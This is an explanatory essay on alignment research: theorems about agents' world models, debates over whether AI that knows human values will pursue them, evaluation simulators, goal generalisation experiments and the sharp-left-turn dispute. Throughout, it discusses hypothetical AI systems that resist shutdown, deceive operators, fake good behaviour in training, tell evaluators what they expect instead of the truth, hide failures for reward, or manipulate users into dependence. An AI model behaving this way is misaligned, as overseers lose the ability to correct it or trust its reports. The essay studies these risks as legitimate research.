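Theorem 1 gives less support to the other half of the common-cause claim, which is about understanding instructions, because it guarantees knowledge only of variables that influence the agent's utility. If a customer's approval affects the score, an agent that copes with every shift must know what causes approval, which will help it predict what the customer would accept as carrying out a request. If the score depends on sales alone, the agent must know what makes people buy, but it needs to know what leaves them well informed only if that affects whether they buy. The theorem therefore allows for a highly robust agent that understands very little of what its designers wanted.

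### What the 2024 theorems require

No existing agent is known to meet the condition of Theorem 1, which requires good decisions under interventions on every relevant variable in the environment, including variables the agent never sees. The CoinRun agent failed when only the coin's position changed. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of shifts still have some causal knowledge, but a less complete model.

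The theorems imply that training can produce a robust agent only if the training data, together with any justified assumptions, are enough to identify the causal structure. They do not imply that training will produce one. For example, to handle shifts in both the features it receives and the labels it predicts, a system must learn the causal relations among them. Richens and Everitt conclude that training a system to handle such shifts involves a hidden problem of causal discovery.

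The researcher must also know the agent's utility. Suppose the bus forecaster earns two points for a correct "late" and one for a correct "on time", but the researcher doesn't know this. The forecaster will switch its answer at a q of about 0.95. A researcher who assumes one point for each would conclude that the bus is on time on 52.5% of days without snow, when the true figure is 70%. This limits the method's use in alignment research, where the worrying case is an agent whose goal nobody is sure of.

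### Agents that can pursue new goals

The 2024 paper considers one goal in many environments, while *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers many goals in one environment. That environment has a finite number of states, and each action moves the agent from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of those probabilities. The agent observes the state fully and can eventually get from any state to any other. Its actions change the world, so the restriction to unmediated tasks does not apply.

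The goals are sequences of sub-goals, sometimes with alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or else find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For an agent that meets this standard on all goals up to depth n, Richens and colleagues proved that its policy determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error no larger than

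√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If the probability P is 0.5, an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals of depth 51 must encode P to within about 0.11. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 501 must encode it to within 0.10. An agent that pursues long goals therefore needs an accurate model even if it usually fails at them. Rare events are an exception, because when P is 0.01, the first agent's permitted error is about 0.02, twice the probability, so it may know nothing of the event. A competent agent may therefore not know about a rare outcome that matters a great deal after deployment.

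The proof again relies on giving the agent a choice. Suppose a stiff lever moves on 70% of a robot's pulls. Before pulling it 100 times, the robot must use its first action to commit to one of two goals: that the lever moves at most k times, or more than k times. A competent robot will choose "more than" when k is small and "at most" when k is large, switching at around 70. The switching point gives an estimate of the probability, and more pulls make the estimate more precise. The proof uses only n of these either-or goals, so the agent need not be good at every possible goal.

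Richens and colleagues also proved that agents which pursue only immediate outcomes need no such model. Even if a short-sighted agent always makes the best choice for the next step, its policy gives no information about the size of any transition probability. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that is. The agent with two messages is short-sighted. To sell as much as possible, it needs to know only that the alarming message sells better, not whether 60% or 30% of readers will buy. So an agent can do harm without the kind of model that these theorems describe. A short-sighted agent may still have learned an accurate model, because the theorem shows only that its task does not require one.

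Real agents often do well at some goals and fail at others, which violates the conditions of the main theorem. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Although every agent failed completely at some goals, a simplified version of their procedure recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This gives some support for the theorem's relevance to real agents, but an environment with 20 fully visible states is very different from the world in which a language model works.

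As in the 2024 paper, an accurate model could be used for any well-defined objective in the same environment. But coping with new goals takes less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows how each overall state leads to the next. That knowledge doesn't tell it which of two things that vary together within a single moment causes the other, which it needs to know when somebody intervenes on one of them. A system might therefore carry out many kinds of unfamiliar instructions in familiar surroundings and still go wrong when the surroundings change.

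The theorems in both papers establish that an agent's policy contains the information in its model, in the sense that somebody could extract it by querying the policy enough times. They do not show that the agent uses the model when it plans or acts, or that the model is stored in any particular part of a network.

### Extensions and a narrower guarantee

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the 2024 result to mediated tasks. In one example, an agent controls a sprinkler. It gains utility when the grass is wet but loses some for using water, and it knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. The task is mediated because the agent's choice affects whether the grass is wet.

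The procedure in Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop paper requires the agent to be optimal under every mixture of local interventions and the researcher to know the agent's utility. The researcher must also know the probabilities of the decision's direct effects in advance, because the procedure does not recover them. In the sprinkler example, it could reveal how the month affects rain, but the researcher would already have to know how rain and the sprinkler together wet the grass. For the two messages, the direct effects are the shares of readers who end up informed or buying, so the researcher would have to know in advance the figures that make the agent's knowledge useful or harmful.

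*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random. An agent that randomises must still learn about its environment, but the model that can be extracted from its choices is less accurate. For randomising agents, the proof requires a failure rate below one half.

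*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts against applying the theorem to an agent's knowledge as a whole. It considers agents that always make the same choice in the same state for a given goal, and proves that unless such an agent is optimal, no limit below 100% on its failure rate holds for goals of every depth. An imperfect agent of this kind can therefore meet the 2025 theorem's condition only up to a particular depth.

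Lu and colleagues proposed testing one transition at a time, using goals whose success depends only on that transition. If the agent does well on these goals, its model of that transition must be accurate, even if it is wrong about others. With a failure rate of 10%, a depth of 51 and a true probability of 0.5, their bound on the error is about 0.04, compared with 0.11 under the 2025 theorem. Whoever runs the test must already know the true probability, because the test compares the agent's choices with it. Under this result, an agent may have an excellent model of the steps its tasks depend on and a completely wrong model of everything else. For the common-cause claim, this means a model learned for one goal will help with another only where both goals depend on the same parts of the world.

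*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement of a low failure rate on every goal with one of low average regret over a set of tests. Its results cover agents that choose partly at random, and some also cover partly hidden environments. They show that in a fully visible environment, good performance reveals roughly what each action would cause, but generally not what would have happened in the same instance if the agent had acted differently. For example, an agent might know that 60% of readers buy after the alarming message and 20% after the plain one, but not whether a particular reader who bought after the alarming message would also have bought after the plain one.

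Nayebi also proved that an agent with low enough regret cannot treat two histories alike if they call for opposite and confident predictions on the tests. For example, suppose two users make the same request, but their earlier conversations show that one would accept a short answer and the other would reject it. If the tests include predicting which answers users will accept, a successful agent must retain whatever distinguishes the two conversations. The theorem does not require this if no test depends on what users would accept.

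## Why knowing what people want does not settle what a model pursues

Even if training gives a model an accurate picture of what people would accept, the theorems on world models don't show what the model would do with it. Writers on AI risk distinguished knowing what people want from caring about it long before any machine could hold a sensible conversation. When capable language models arrived, people began to dispute how much of the older argument still applied.

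### The genie that knows

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until events match a condition its user has set. The user's mother is inside a burning building, so he sets the condition that she gets far from its centre. The device can meet this condition by throwing her out. He might add an emergency button and set the device to avoid, above almost everything else, any outcome in which he presses it. A burning beam might then kill him before he reaches the button, which would also satisfy the device's settings. The story is about how much a wish leaves out, and the Pump in it understands nothing.

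A natural reply is that an intelligent machine would know what he meant. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, answered in 2013 with the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He was responding to optimists who argued that a machine that can't distinguish making people happy from putting them all on a drug drip is too confused about the world to be dangerous. If it can make the distinction, they argued, we only need to tell it to do what we mean.

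Bensinger objected that intelligence guarantees at most that the machine's picture of the world includes our values. Its actions depend on its goals, which its programmers have to supply before it is clever enough to help them. A superintelligence could work out that its makers would have preferred different goals, but it would change its goals only if it already aimed to do what they wanted. He also thought that competence was easier to achieve than good values, because competence helps with nearly every goal and a machine can improve it step by step as the results of its actions reveal its mistakes. Sharing human values helps with hardly any other goal, and a machine with half-good values might well make them worse when it revised them.

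The argument assumes that programmers write an explicit goal before the machine knows anything about people. Developers of language models work in the opposite order. Pre-training gives a model a working knowledge of human concepts, and post-training then shapes its behaviour, so the model may already have the concept its developers want it to act on. This weakens Bensinger's point about timing, but post-training may still tie the model's choices to a similar concept instead of the intended one.

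### Barnett's challenge and the replies

By 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 followed ordinary requests sensibly and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that people at MIRI should therefore consider alignment easier than they had before. His claim was about an intermediate problem called value identification, which is to obtain an explicit function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. He said explicitly that he was not accusing them of having expected advanced AI to be ignorant of human values.

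A model's internal understanding of human values does not solve value identification, because the model might lie or stay silent. But anybody could describe an outcome to GPT-4 and read its judgement, and Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to use later models' judgements as the function that value identification requires. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or had completely solved value identification.

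Barnett supported the historical part of his case with MIRI's own documents, which raise two concerns. In its 2017 technical agenda, MIRI notes that people who learn what evolution "intended" sex for do not give up contraception, so a machine that works out its makers' intentions need not adopt them. MIRI also calls it implausible that operators could write out their full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. In a talk that year, Nate Soares of MIRI used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which he called fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect AI systems of the near future to fail badly at such tasks.

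Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He thought the complexity of wishes mattered because all of it has to get into the machine's preferences, and a complicated target is harder to put there than a simple one. He later added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* making the same distinction between what a machine can predict and what it prefers.

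Barnett claimed that one of two obstacles had largely gone, while his critics maintained that it had never been the main one. Both sides could agree about everything GPT-4 did and still disagree about how useful a readable source of human judgement was. One participant in the debate reduced Barnett's proposal to a piece of code that asks GPT what is good, and Barnett accepted the summary. Another answered that a program could just as easily dial a random telephone number and ask whoever picked up. That comparison understates how useful language models are, because a stranger lacks context and is too slow to consult about every decision. A language model could supply its judgements in the middle of a system's reasoning, but they help only if something makes the system act on them.

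A defender of MIRI's position argued that it is harder to train a model to act on human values than to know them, because the world corrects false beliefs but not wrong preferences. A flaw in reasoning that makes a model worse at economics will probably make it worse at astrophysics too, so training on almost any demanding task helps to correct the flaw. Such training doesn't correct indifference to human welfare, which makes the model no worse at either subject. A critic replied that trainers decide what gets corrected, and that if half of the training examples reward good conduct, training penalises a model as much for behaving badly as for getting its facts wrong.

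The critic is right about bad conduct that shows up in training, but the defender meant a harder case, in which the conduct looks good. Suppose developers want an AI to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe, but it acquires the goal of calculating digits of pi. It also believes that making diamond is the best way to achieve this goal, perhaps because it has inferred that its programmers want diamond. It then makes diamond as well as an AI with the intended goal would, so both would receive the same feedback on their behaviour.

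Some participants doubted that language models have preferences separate from their predictions, since answering a request sensibly involves both at once. Vojta Kovarik granted that current models do care about our preferences, but he saw the problem as making powerful systems care robustly, meaning that they have no competing aims, generalise correctly and still behave well under much stronger optimisation. He said he would change his mind if, for example, developers could, without extra filters, make language models that users cannot trick into breaking their rules.

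Soares also thought that everyday cases were too easy a test. A model may know to call an ambulance for a woman in labour whose car has a flat tyre, but it is much harder to find concepts that remain good when a powerful system optimises for them. He recalled Yudkowsky's old worry about a machine that is unsure whether its objective is what people value or what they approve of. The machine could make something that only looks good and, if people reward it, learn that its objective is approval.

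### Perfect feedback and honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise a version of this worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider how to train an AI system to report what it believes, including its beliefs about things its developers cannot observe.

The main example is a weather reporter. It receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind speed from a weather station and answers questions about the weather. The developers see the same readings, and in training they give it one point for an answer that matches the relevant reading and none otherwise. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers cannot check answers about it in this way. But sunshine affects the readings, so the reporter may be able to infer it from them.

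The reporter must also handle distribution shifts. It might receive reports from a hotter country, where the average temperature is 20°C instead of 10°C. Or the wind gauge might jam and always show no wind, while the developers check the answers against another station. A good reporter that learns of the fault will stop repeating "no wind" and estimate the wind from the other readings and from how windy it usually is. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it makes the best possible choices under every shift. Richens and Everitt proved that, under some conditions, such an agent must have an accurate causal model.

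An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the agent considers most likely. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes give an honest answer that is wrong. But if an agent is capable enough and can observe enough to determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Developers might therefore hope to train honesty by rewarding correct answers.

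However, somebody has to decide which answers are correct. Suppose, to extend the paper's weather example, that an evaluator also marks answers about sunshine and assumes the sun shone on every warm, dry day. This is always right at the inland stations used in training, so two different reporters could earn full marks there. One gives its own best guess about the sunshine, and the other gives the answer it predicts the evaluator will consider correct. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind an evaluation simulator.

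Both reporters then move to a coastal station, where warm, dry days without wind are usually foggy. Both of them know this, but the evaluator does not. On one of these foggy days, the honest reporter answers that there was no sunshine, while the simulator, which knows just as much about the weather, answers that there was.

The paper illustrates this step with an AI that predicts whether computer code is correct. An engineer's labels may be right for every piece of code in training, but the engineer will miss subtle faults in harder code. Training does not determine whether the AI will report those faults or predict the labels the engineer would give.

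The theorem depends on what the paper calls goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if, in every training situation, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. The paper also defines goal misgeneralisation more strictly than Shah and colleagues did, by requiring the agent's choices to be optimal for the training objective during training and for the substitute goal in new situations.

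The proof starts with an agent that makes the best choices for the substitute goal in every possible situation. Because of the ambiguity, its choices during training are also the best ones for the intended goal. A method that might produce any agent that chooses optimally in training might therefore produce this one. If the two goals diverge badly in some situation outside training, the agent will fail there.

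A model trained to be honest could learn to say what is most likely true or to say what the evaluator believes. Training cannot distinguish these goals as long as the evaluator never makes a mistake during it. If the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation, a training method that does not favour one robustly capable agent over another may produce an evaluation simulator, which says what the evaluator would believe, instead of an honest agent. Feedback based only on behaviour therefore cannot guarantee honesty, even if the feedback is perfect.

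The theorem rules out certainty but does not give a probability of failure. It is consistent with a method that produces an honest reporter in 999 of every 1,000 training runs, or in only one of every 1,000. It also does not imply that simulators become more common as models become more capable.

A method counts as indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could produce either kind of agent. A method would not be indifferent if developers knew that their networks always settled on honest reporting, or if they could read a model's beliefs from its internal activity and reward honesty directly. The proof shows that good behaviour in training does not establish honesty. The strength of such behaviour as evidence of honesty depends on facts about networks that the proof does not cover.

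The outcome is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Friedl and colleagues proved that every robustly capable agent is then dishonest. Suppose the training data include foggy days at the coastal station that the evaluator mistakes for sunny ones. On those days, only the answer "sunshine" earns the point, so an honest reporter loses it. This is goal misspecification, since the feedback itself is wrong. A reporter that could not predict the evaluator's errors would generally score highest by giving its own best guess. In this setting, dishonesty helps only an agent that understands its evaluator, as one would expect from the precondition claim.

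Barnett asked for a function that matches ordinary human judgement, and an evaluation simulator is close to one. Its evaluations would be adequate where people can judge outcomes well, but would mislead people about the outcomes they misjudge, which are the ones they most need advice on.

The results assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables and share a language for asking about them. A very capable model might have no belief that corresponds to a human question, which would make it difficult even to define an honest answer.

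### Which goal a network learns

When several goals fit the training equally well, the training reward alone does not determine which one a network ends up pursuing. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents that learned to find objects in small mazes. An agent earned one point for reaching the target and lost a tenth of a point for each step that did not reach it. If the target was a red cross, the agent could earn full reward by going to red things or by going to crosses.

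The researchers trained 12 agents on one kind of object each. They also trained copies of these agents on a second object, which added 96 agents, for a total of 108 training histories. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, such as a red ring and a black cross, and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 runs for each pair. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training.

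Most of the agents' choices in these new mazes were consistent. For each agent, the researchers used some of the object pairs to give every object a single score, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape tended to influence the choices more than colour did. The cross was the most salient feature, meaning the one that training most readily made attractive, and black was the least salient. Features of the first target stayed attractive after a second stage of training that did not reward them.

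Brown and Young then built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. In a stripped-down version, the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed level and divides the increase among its features in proportion to the square of their salience. Suppose that the level is 5, that all values start at zero and that shapes are twice as salient as colours (these numbers are invented). After training on red crosses, the values are:

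Cross: 5 × 4/(4 + 1) = 4

Red: 5 × 1/(4 + 1) = 1

A black cross is now worth 4 and a red ring 1. The model converts the difference into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³), so the agent will prefer the black cross about 95% of the time.

Next, the same agent trains on black crosses. Since a black cross is already worth 4, training adds only 1, and black receives just 0.2 of that, compared with the 1 it would have reached in an agent that started with black crosses. Brown and Young observed this effect in their agents, which learned to value the new feature much less when the second target shared a feature with the first.

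The full model also lets training on one feature change the value of another. With 57 parameters, it covered 298 agents, including some trained with irrelevant objects in the maze. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives the researchers tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order had a real but fairly small effect.

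The experiments all used mazes, one type of network, one training algorithm and one random starting point for each training history. Other researchers had already found that networks of this type favour shape. The agents also had no understanding of anybody's wishes. But the study suggests that the choice between equally rewarded goals follows regular patterns, which developers might learn to predict. It gives no reason to expect agents to pursue the intended goal, because salience depends on the network and its training history, not on the designers' intentions.

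In a language model, understanding could affect which goals are easy to learn. One participant in the Barnett debate proposed asking which goal is simplest to specify, given everything the model already represents. A model that understands people well already represents what they want, so training may need only a small change to make it pursue that. However, it also represents what they would approve of, what they would fail to notice and what would earn a high score, which is what a reward-seeking model pursues. Better understanding therefore also makes it easier to learn the goals that are hardest to tell apart from the intended one.

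### Making instructions the goal

One proposal is that developers try to give a system the main goal of doing what an authorised person asks, as that person intends it, instead of human values of its own. The agent from the earlier example, which can send readers a plain message or an alarming one, would then send the plain message if the company asked for well-informed readers and the alarming one if it asked for sales. A better causal model would help it with either request, and a better understanding of the request would make it less likely to carry out the wrong one. If a system really had this goal, understanding would directly improve its alignment.

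Supporters think this is easier than instilling human values, and more likely to be what developers try. Companies already train models to follow instructions, and they would struggle to sell a model that often ignored them. Developers also would not have to work out everything people value, because the system could ask. Its user could tell it to be honest about its plans, to predict the effects of a major request and wait for approval before acting, or to stop. Such a system would describe its plan for the burning building before throwing anyone out.

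A system that aims to complete its current task has a reason to keep people from stopping it, since it can't, for example, fetch coffee once somebody has switched it off. Supporters have suggested that it should prioritise the next instruction instead. But a system that is switched off receives no more instructions, so it would still have a reason to resist, and it might also try to influence the next instruction. Another suggestion is to rank its aims, with shutting down when told to first, remaining open to new instructions second, and finishing the current task third. Even people who favour the general approach consider this ranking a clumsy fix.

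An obedient system can still be misused or given foolish instructions, and it may have to choose whom to obey when several people claim authority over it. Skilled users can get language models to ignore their restrictions, and training that puts more weight on following instructions might make models more willing to obey these users.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and solve difficult problems, so following instructions competes with other aims. A system with a long memory could also reinterpret its aims as it reasons about them, with results that are hard to predict.

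Bensinger's objection applies here too, because developers who choose instruction-following as the goal still have to train the model to have it. The goals "do what the user means" and "do what the user will believe was meant" earn a model the same reward whenever the user can judge the result correctly. If a model has learned the second goal, understanding the user better makes it better at passing off bad work as good. Understanding therefore improves safety only if training has already produced the right goal.

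The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out what would have to hold for instruction-following to work on dangerous inputs, meaning situations in which a model could act against its developers and succeed. Developers cannot afford to learn from failures in such situations, so they have to rely on what they see in safe ones. Carlsmith's account has four requirements:

1. The model follows instructions on safe inputs, and the developers can evaluate accurately whether it does.
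2. The model is not faking good behaviour on those inputs to mislead the developers about what it would do elsewhere.
3. The developers understand generalisation well enough to be justifiably confident that the model will also follow instructions on the dangerous inputs it meets.
4. The instructions it has on those inputs rule out the harmful behaviour.

Better understanding affects these requirements differently. It helps most with the instructions, because a model that knows what its developers mean can fill in what they forgot to write. It makes faking harder to rule out, because a model needs that understanding to fake. Accurate evaluation depends on the developers' own knowledge, as the fog at the coastal station illustrates. Developers would also need a science of generalisation. Brown and Young's model is an early example, but so far it predicts only which coloured shapes an agent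 will approach in a maze.

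## The dispute over whether capability generalises further than alignment

Without a science of generalisation, people have had to argue from general principles about whether a model's competence or its good behaviour will hold up better in unfamiliar situations. If competence holds up better, a model that follows instructions well today may later pursue the wrong goal skilfully. A model whose good behaviour holds up better is more likely to fail at its task in such situations than to work against the people who set it.

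### Soares's sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that some AI system will eventually become competent far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its good behaviour will then turn out to be shallow and fail to carry over. He called this transition a sharp left turn. He argued that the system would not have to redesign itself, since humans far outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

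The prediction has four main premises:

1. General competence spreads to new fields without training in each of them. Humans landed on the Moon although their ancestors never had to build rockets to survive.
2. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking and effective action, because a simple logical structure underlies them, as arithmetic underlies every sum about apples. Soares pictures a well that learning systems slide into.
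3. A system in this well could be pursuing almost any goal, and no similar well pulls its goal towards the one its developers want.
4. Competence works against safety training. A system that plans ahead has a reason to avoid being switched off, and so to overcome a trained habit of allowing shutdown.

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, to leave the landscape of Minecraft intact and to answer moral questions correctly, so the company concludes that alignment is easy. The company has also trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. After the left turn, the AI still avoids this error in reasoning, but it starts avoiding shutdown and deceives its operators when this is useful.

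Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes, but they evolved hunger and sexual desire rather than a wish to pass on genes. These desires served reproduction well until people invented contraception. Some of Soares's critics draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same history, because most people still want children and the species is in no danger of dying out from low birth rates.

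Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), considers evolution too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions. He instead imagines a designer who gives the humans of 100,000 years ago a taste for sweet food and checks that it leads them to eat well in the Africa of the time. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, Coca-Cola and drugs that suppress hunger. These surprises come from options that people created for themselves. An AI that kept making discoveries would also produce its own distribution shifts, and its developers could not test it in advance on inventions that did not yet exist.

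### Why training might produce competence more reliably

Soares asserted his second and third premises more than he argued for them. Lucius Bushnaq, of the company Goodfire AI, gave fuller arguments in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, published in August 2026.

His first argument is that general ability improves a model's score even though the training environment is never quite what its developers think it is. The labels contain errors, the software has bugs, and the model finds strategies nobody considered. If developers meant to train a model on weather records but accidentally gave it the Spanish Wikipedia, it would learn less about the weather than they hoped, but it would still know more than before. Even a model that cheats in a mathematics test has to become cleverer to do so, provided the checking is good.

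Aligned behaviour has no such advantage, and it often lowers the score. Raters may prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones. A model with something like human empathy might stop partway through ten million calculus problems to wonder whether it should be doing something more worthwhile, and training will favour one that doesn't. Bushnaq adds that trainers may not recognise truly aligned behaviour. In such cases the feedback itself is wrong, so the failure is goal misspecification and begins before any distribution shift. He expects the problem to grow as developers rely more on long, open-ended reinforcement learning, where it is hard to guess which goals will score best.

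How much this matters depends on how much aligned behaviour lowers a model's training score. In an earlier version of the argument, the empathetic model used an extra 0.03% of its computation on such worries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem assumes that training stops within some margin of the best possible score, and the drop in score from so little extra computation could easily fall within that margin. The argument is more convincing where the drop is large, for example where a model gets no marks for admitting it failed at a task and full marks for hiding the failure.

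MIRI's defender had argued that the world corrects false beliefs but not wrong preferences. Bushnaq's second argument extends this point to what a model does after training, using two examples. In the first, a model has learned to calculate logarithms, but it has also learned from its training data to expect the answers to logarithm problems to almost always begin with the digit 2. Later it writes a program to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm. The habit gives it a wrong number, and the program works badly. Because the model is trying to get the simulation right, it looks for the error, finds it and ignores the habit the next time, without a trainer having to step in.

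In the second example, developers try to teach a model to be nice, but flattery sometimes earns a higher score. The model comes to value doing things that seem nice and also making people psychologically dependent on it. It may well notice this second desire, but making users dependent doesn't cause a program to crash, so whether the model gets rid of the desire depends on what else it values. It might give up the flattery, give up the niceness or merge the two into a new trait.

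Bushnaq finds the same pattern in people. A rush of adrenaline helps someone who meets a tiger but hinders a pupil in a mathematics test, so pupils learn to calm themselves. But people don't try in the same way to make sexual desire serve reproduction again.

The contrast is less sharp while people supervise the model. Users or their families may complain about a manipulative model, and its developers can then retrain it. But this correction depends on somebody noticing the problem, whereas the bridge simulation would fail even if nobody were supervising the model. A user who has become dependent on the model may also be the least likely to complain.

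### Millidge's case that judging is easier than doing

Beren Millidge reached the opposite conclusion in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He began with a conjecture, made in passing in a paper on training language models, that a reward model usually generalises better than the model it trains. Reward models are often very simple, sometimes a single layer on top of a language model, and developers put little effort into training them. If such a small addition is enough to judge answers, the language model must already represent most of what matters for judging them. Millidge thinks that it learns human values almost automatically, because people write about them constantly. He contrasted this with the poor performance of AI agents on long tasks in messy environments, a gap that has narrowed considerably since 2024.

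He also argued that judging an outcome is generally easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it for themselves, and there are many more critics than people who can do better. Byrnes, explaining this line of thought, says he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. People can therefore have preferences about actions that nobody can yet carry out.

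Uncertainty is also easier to handle when judging outcomes than when working out how to achieve them. A model that is uncertain whether an outcome is good can treat it as bad and avoid it, usually without losing much, but pessimism won't help it find a way to reach a goal.

Most of this evidence concerns whether AI systems understand what people want, not whether they pursue it. Millidge largely uses "alignment" to mean the ability to judge outcomes, and concludes that AI systems are unlikely to remain ignorant of human values as they improve. Soares never predicted that they would remain ignorant. Millidge also says that it is trivial to make an agent plan according to a given set of values, but that he does not fully understand how to instil values in the part of an agent that works by learned habit.

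His argument is still relevant to how agents behave, because developers use reward models to train them. If a reward model stays accurate in situations that the agent cannot yet handle, it can give the right feedback on each new skill as the agent acquires it. Soares's third premise would then matter much less, since the reward model would correct the agent's goals much as failed experiments correct its beliefs.

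Reward models don't always generalise well. Researchers compared two kinds built on the same language model and training data. One used an added component to calculate its score, and the other used the probability the language model assigned to each answer. The second kind relied more on superficial features of the wording and often did worse on new examples. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's reward model also lost accuracy when truthful answers no longer tended to be the ones that followed instructions. Checking a proof is an unusually favourable case because the standard of correctness is exact, and nobody has such a standard for an economic plan whose effects will take decades to appear.

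Pessimism about uncertain outcomes also helps only when a reward model can detect its own uncertainty. In Friedl and colleagues' problem, the evaluator who takes every warm, dry day for a sunny one has no doubts, so pessimism would not change that judgement. Millidge also grants that an agent trained hard against a reward model may discover the model's blind spots, especially if the agent is much more powerful than the model.

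### Treating the goal as a scientific question

Roger Dearnaley offered another reason for optimism in *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner* (2023), where STEM means science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and AGI means artificial general intelligence. He argues that an AI could hardly become powerful enough to threaten everyone without being able to do scientific research, and that doing such research requires habits of mind that would also protect the AI from many alignment failures.

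To be a good scientist, an AI would have to keep several hypotheses in mind, estimate how likely each one is, and look for a cheap and safe experiment that would tell them apart. It would also have to know where its models stop working, since an equation that describes a gas well at one pressure may fail at another. And it would have to allow for the fact that the best-looking of many uncertain options tends to be overrated.

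Suppose the AI is a value learner, which tries to find out what people prefer and acts on its best current estimate. Its model of human preferences then has limits, like any other scientific model. It will avoid outcomes so unusual that it can't predict how people would feel about them, and it will try to study people further before attempting anything drastic. In CoinRun, such an agent would try both possible goals, or ask, as soon as it reached a level with the coin in a different place.

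Dearnaley infers that value learners would improve their own alignment, and that any system starting close enough to human values will move closer. This pull toward human values amounts to the second well that Soares says does not exist. On this view, developers don't have to specify human values exactly. An alien zookeeper who cared about its humans could start with a short guide to keeping them alive and would want to learn the rest.

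Dearnaley's argument depends on the openly stated assumption that the AI wants to know the right goal. In an invented example, a town asks an AI to plan new housing, and the AI could make room by draining a marsh. It estimates a 90% chance that residents would gain 10 units of value and a 10% chance that they would lose 100, because the marsh matters to them in ways they did not mention. The delay from asking them first would lose 1 unit. If the AI wants what the residents want, draining the marsh at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. Another AI makes the same estimates but wants houses, which are worth 10 to it whatever the residents think.

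| Choice | AI that wants what residents want | AI that wants houses |
|---|---|---|
| Drain the marsh at once | −1 | 10 |
| Ask, and drain it only if they agree | 8 | 8 |
| Leave the marsh alone | 0 | 0 |

Both AIs reason equally well about what the residents might want, but only one has a motive to ask them. Scientific competence would therefore protect people from an AI that is mistaken about its goal and wants to find out, but not from one that already has a different goal. Dearnaley himself predicts disaster if developers give a scientifically capable AI a fixed goal that they have devised.

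He also leaves aside AIs that are dangerous only because they are good at manipulating people, and admits that an AI might master physics before it could study human preferences competently. Soares agrees that it would be better to point an AI at a process for discovering what people value than to write the values down. But he thinks even that is far too difficult for the first AGI, which he expects people to build and deploy in a hurry.

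### Values that come with human text

Both Soares and Dearnaley describe AI in general, whereas today's leading systems begin by learning to predict what people write. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), Carlsmith argues that this difference makes the comparison with evolution misleading. Natural selection had no way to make early humans care about spreading their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model already has concepts such as honesty and helpfulness when post-training begins. He thinks these concepts are therefore more likely to guide the model's behaviour, although he grants that this is not guaranteed.

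Some optimists go further and argue that a model trained to imitate people learns their concern for others along with their knowledge. Its values should then generalise about as far as human values do, and it should become unsure in roughly the situations that would trouble a thoughtful person. But people also cut corners when they expect nobody to find out, and rulers who cannot be removed often govern worse the longer they stay in power. One proponent therefore expects only a human degree of alignment, and warns that later training could spoil even that.

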